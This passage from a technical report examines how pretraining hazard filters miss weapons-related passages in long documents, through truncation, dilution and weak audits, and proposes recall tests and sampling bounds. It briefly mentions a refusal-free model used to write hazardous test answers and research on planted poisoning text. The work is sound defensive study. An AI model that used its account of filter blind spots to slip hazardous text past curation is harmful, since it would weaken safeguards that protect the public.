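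*DETER* also tests a different response to passages that a filter misses. The researchers trained the model on the text left after document filtering, but every 50 steps they took one step that made it worse at predicting the removed medical documents. This added about 2% to the training computation. In the largest model, recovering medical knowledge then took 20 times as much medical text as after document filtering alone, but this was still only about 2 million tokens.

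The damage extended to medical text that the researchers had not used in these steps, so the method might partly compensate for passages left in the corpus. It can't locate those passages, and it counters them only as far as its effects generalize. Restricting the steps to medical tokens did less harm to biology but also gave less protection. In a small model, recovery took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much text as after document filtering when the steps used only medical tokens, and 3.1 times as much when they used whole documents. The documents were about 71% medical, so the restriction excluded little harmless text, and errors in the token labels may also have weakened the effect.

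### The methods compared

The table below applies each method to a 17,000-token document. Relative cost is the number of tokens the encoders process, divided by the number they process when reading only the opening. It ignores differences in model size and assumes the developer sets no length limit for the methods that read everything.

| Method | Share of text read | Relative cost | Main failure |
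|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only, 512 tokens | 3% | 1 | Misses anything after the opening |
| Longformer, 4,096 tokens | 24% | 8 | Misses later text and may underweight short passages |
| Sliding window, 512 tokens | 100% | 44 | More false alarms in longer documents |
| Hierarchical model (ToBERT) | 100% | 132 | Segment vectors may lose the relevant detail |
| Attention over sentences | 100% | 33 | Encodes each sentence without its context |
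| Opening and random sentences | 6% | 2 | Usually misses most or all of a single hazardous page |
| CogLTX | Selector 100%, classifier 3% | At least 35 | The classifier never sees what the selector rejects |
| Token-level scoring | 100% | 33 | Leaves steps that use ordinary words |

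## Would the usual tests of a hazard filter reveal what it misses?

Developers have mostly tested hazard filters by scoring the classifier on a labeled test set, reviewing documents it flagged, or quizzing a model trained on the filtered data. A filter could do well on all of these tests and still miss hazardous passages deep inside theses and manuals.

### Test documents that are probably all short

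Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing Anthropic's classifiers, so they used a language model to write some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The hazardous ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, written by a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. The language-model judge scored an F1 of 0.96 on this test set, narrowly beating the smaller fine-tuned classifier.

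The judge performed worse in pretraining than this result suggested. When the researchers added it as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier, the trained models' WMDP scores rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

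One possible difference is length, which they did not test. An answer to an exam question is probably a few hundred words long and stays on one subject. A classifier that reads only 512 tokens would receive nearly the same input from such an answer as one that reads everything, so the F1 score could not show which would miss a procedure on page 60 of a long document.

With the final filter, which used only the fine-tuned classifier, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Missed documents may explain some of the remaining margin, but harmless texts and clues in the questions may also contribute. On the biology part of WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right.

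The quiz is also too coarse to detect small differences between filters. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the quiz could not reliably distinguish two filters whose results differed by less than about 1.1 points, over a third of the filter's effect. Both the classifier test and the quiz took their questions from WMDP, so a hazard that the benchmark does not cover would affect neither result.

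Two classifiers with similar test scores may also miss different documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same labels for a filter meant to keep factual documents. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent gains, which indicated that the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

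### Audits of flagged documents

Chen and colleagues also reviewed samples of flagged documents by hand and found that the samples matched the information the filter was meant to remove. Such a review can measure precision but not recall, because it excludes the documents the classifier missed.

Minder and colleagues ran a larger audit of this kind on Maini and colleagues' safety classifier, which scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5. It rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign, including safety data sheets, source code and domain registration records. Of 1,000 documents the classifier had scored 3 or 4, it rated 0.3% as severe. The low precision did little damage in this project because the researchers used the scores mainly to choose documents for added commentary.

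Minder and colleagues point out that their audit does not measure misses, because it sampled only documents that had scored at least 3. These documents make up 4.7% of the deduplicated corpus.

The audit's figures are consistent with very different miss rates, depending on how many of those unsampled documents are severe. Extrapolated from the sample, severe documents that scored 3 or more make up about 0.04% of the corpus. If one in 25,000 of the documents that scored below 3 were also severe, the classifier would have missed about 9% of all severe documents. If the rate were one in 2,500, it would have missed half.

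Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on flagged documents alone, however many there are, cannot put any useful limit on the number of misses. The proof compares two corpora with the same flagged documents and the same labels on them. The kept documents are all harmless in one corpus and all hazardous in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged documents cannot tell the two corpora apart, so any limit that is valid for both must allow for every kept document being hazardous. The second corpus is unrealistic, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the kept documents, usually that the classifier works.

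### Do misses change what a model learns?

A filter's misses would matter less if models learned little from them. The best evidence on biological hazards comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on data filtered in different ways. They measured hazardous knowledge by proxy, with 868 multiple-choice questions and 1,076 questions in the harder cloze format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

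| Filter on main pretraining data | Filter on annealing data | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Word search | Word search | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Word search | Word search, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Word search, then classifier | Word search, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Word search, then classifier | Word search | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

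Letting the classifier make the final decision on the documents that the word search had caught returned nearly half of those in the annealing data to the training set, but raised the average only from 29.9% to 30.5%. If many of the returned documents had been hazardous, the model should have learned noticeably more, so the classifier's misses seem to have done little harm in this experiment.

This puts only a loose limit on the harm from misses, because all the filters began with the same word search and kept the pretraining documents it did not catch, over 91% of the total. Any hazardous text in those documents reached all four filtered models and could be one reason their averages are still about five points above guessing.

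The comparison also doesn't test truncation, because the classifier read every chunk of the documents it received, and documents in the main corpus average only about 1,220 tokens. Small differences between rows are probably noise, since adding the classifier to the annealing stage lowered the multiple-choice score from 35.4% to 34.0% even though the filter then removed fewer documents. The questions also mostly test facts that many papers repeat, so a model could learn a rare procedure from one missed thesis without its score changing.

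Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied misses directly by leaving a known share of unwanted text in the training data. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories remained. This result probably overstates the problem for technical hazards, because any Spanish story teaches words and grammar that occur in all the others, while a page about one procedure may teach little about another.

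Shilov and colleagues' second experiment used Wikipedia and relied on the errors of a real topic classifier. A filter that removed only articles labeled as biology left the model with more biology knowledge than one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They had expected this, since articles with other labels can also contain biology. Medical text on the web also appears in documents that a classifier doesn't flag. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, although about 77% contained at least one medical token.

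These models were tiny, and larger ones tend to learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted text that found the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a filter for a larger model and corpus would have to miss a smaller share of documents to give the same protection.

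They also propose a way to limit the damage from misses. The developer trains only a small, dedicated set of the model's parameters on text labeled as unwanted, then deletes those parameters after training. Unlabeled text of the same kind tends to update the same parameters. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the model learned only as much Spanish as it would have from about 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

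### Measuring recall by position and length

A test set that could reveal truncation would need long documents with labels on each chunk. Experts or a judge would mark the hazardous passages, and the developer would calculate recall by document length and by how deep in the document each passage appears. A judge that labels one short chunk at a time is less likely to overlook a passage than one that reads the whole document, but experts would still have to check hazards that depend on distant parts of the document.

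The pattern of results would help to identify the cause of the misses:

| Problem | The passage is later, in documents of the same length | The document is longer, with the passage still at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Recall drops sharply at the end of the window | No change |
| Position effect | Recall rises or falls within the window | Little change |
| Dilution | Little change | Recall falls until the document fills the window |

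Four length groups and five positions make 20 combinations. If each has 100 hazardous documents and the true recall is 80%, the estimates will usually be within eight points of that figure. That is precise enough to detect a sharp drop but not a gradual decline of a few points. The developer should also include harmless documents of every length, because a sliding window can keep recall steady while false alarms increase with length.

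Finding 2,000 hazardous documents of the right lengths may be impossible, but a developer could run the same test on a harmless subject, such as medicine, with a classifier of the same design. This would measure the effects of the window and the reading rule, but not how well the real filter recognizes hazards.

### Moving one passage through the same document

Natural documents differ in more than where the hazard appears. A paper with a hazardous procedure near the start is often entirely about that procedure, while a thesis with one in chapter 5 may have an unrelated title. Lower recall on such theses could therefore come from the procedure's position, the document's length or the less revealing opening.

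A developer can isolate the effect of position by putting the same known passage at several depths in a document and comparing the scores. Coelho and colleagues did this with search engines, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the position, share and dilution of harmful sentences in lists. A test of a hazard filter should use complete documents and the exact software that filters the corpus, including any code that truncates the text before it reaches the classifier.

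The developer also needs to score the document without the passage. If the filter already flags that version, moving the passage will reveal little about recall. Moving a harmless passage of the same length to the same places would show whether the break in the text affects the score. Recording the scores as well as the final decisions also helps, because a passage may lose most of its effect on the score before the document falls below the threshold.

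Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for drawing conclusions from tests with such variants. Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 300 hazardous documents, makes ten versions of each with the passage in different places, and finds that the filter flags all 3,000. Then, with 97.5% confidence, at most 1.2% of similar documents would have a version the filter misses. The calculation uses 300, not 3,000, because versions of one document are not independent. The bound covers only the kinds of variant the developer chose in advance.

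### Reading a sample of the kept documents

Neither of those tests shows how much hazardous text is in the actual training data. To measure that, someone has to read a random sample of the documents the filter kept, each in full.

If a share *p* of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that *n* random documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

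*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

For *n* = 3,000, the limit is just under 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues' word search kept about 375 million pretraining documents, and even 0.1% of those is 375,000. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 documents, and lowering it to one in a million would require 3 million.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how common the hazard is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate recall by sampling both the documents a search retrieved and those it did not. The table applies this idea to two invented corpora. In each, the auditor finds no hazard in 3,000 kept documents, and exactly 40% of the removed documents are assumed to be hazardous, for simplicity.

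| | Common hazard | Rare hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Documents removed | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 20,000 | 400 |
| Most hazardous documents that could remain | 948 | 997 |
| Lowest recall consistent with the audit | 95% | 29% |

To show a recall of at least 90% for the rare hazard, the auditor would have to read about 67,000 kept documents and find none that contain it. Choosing documents more cleverly cannot avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that any audit that guarantees fewer than *m* misses among *N* kept documents must read on the order of *N*/*m* of them, even if it uses earlier labels to choose the next document.

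When lawyers use software to find documents relevant to a lawsuit, they can sample the unreviewed documents to estimate what share are relevant, which they call "elusion." According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points, and the field became oddly fixated on that sample size. That estimate would be too imprecise to be useful for a hazard filter, since 2% of 375 million documents is 7.5 million.

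Legal reviewers can also tolerate missing documents that repeat what they have already found. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) therefore estimates the chance that the missed documents contain a topic that the found documents don't cover. A hazard filter needs a stricter standard, because one missed copy of a hazardous procedure leaves it in the training data.

**Long documents** need their own sample. If one document in 20 is longer than 17,000 tokens, as in FinePDFs, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of them. Finding no hazard in those 150 would show only that the rate among long documents is below 2%, a limit 20 times as high as the one for the whole sample. The developer could draw 3,000 documents from the long ones alone. Even if all were 90,000-token theses, they would total 270 million tokens. At the prices given earlier, a judge could read them for about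 $34 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or $810 with Gemini 4 Neon, plus the cost of repeating the instructions for each chunk.

Errors by the judge weaken the result, since the formula assumes correct labels. If the judge catches at least 79% of hazardous documents, the limit of 0.1% rises to about 0.13%. That 79% has to hold for the documents that the filter missed, where the judge's recall may be much lower than it is in general. A filter trained on a judge's labels may miss the same kinds of documents as the judge, so the auditor should have a different judge or human experts label at least part of the sample.

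Once a developer has used the misses found in an audit to improve a filter, testing the new version requires a new sample. The old sample can no longer show how well the filter works, because the filter was fitted to it.

### The closest tests so far

Nobody seems to have published any of these three tests for a filter that targets weapons knowledge. Mendu and colleagues came close to the third for harmful content in general. They used GPT-4 Omni to classify 3 million web pages from Common Crawl and from two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. It rated 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, so the filters used to build C4 and FineWeb had left in a considerable amount of harmful text.

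A hazard audit with that many documents could detect rates of around one in a million. But this judge misses about a fifth of harmful pages, and without page lengths the results do not show whether the remaining harm was in long documents.

Other researchers have built search indexes for entire corpora. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes one for the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and includes a search for 17 chemical-agent terms. The paper counts occurrences instead of calculating their share of the corpus, citing earlier findings that what a model learns depends on how often something appears in its training data.

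To find misses caused by truncation, a developer could search a full-text index of the kept documents for listed terms that occur only in text the classifier did not read, then have experts check the results. This would find misses faster than random sampling, but it could not show how many remain, because the search would not return hazardous passages without listed terms.

Another approach is to start with documents collected independently of the filter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes taking useful factual pages from the top five results of web searches and looking for them in the developers' own data. The filters had kept 35% of the pages and discarded 24%, and the other 41% had never been in the raw corpus. The filters had therefore discarded about four in ten of the useful pages they could have kept. For a hazard filter, experts could list long documents with known hazardous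 passages, and the developer could check how many of those in the raw corpus the filter had failed to remove.
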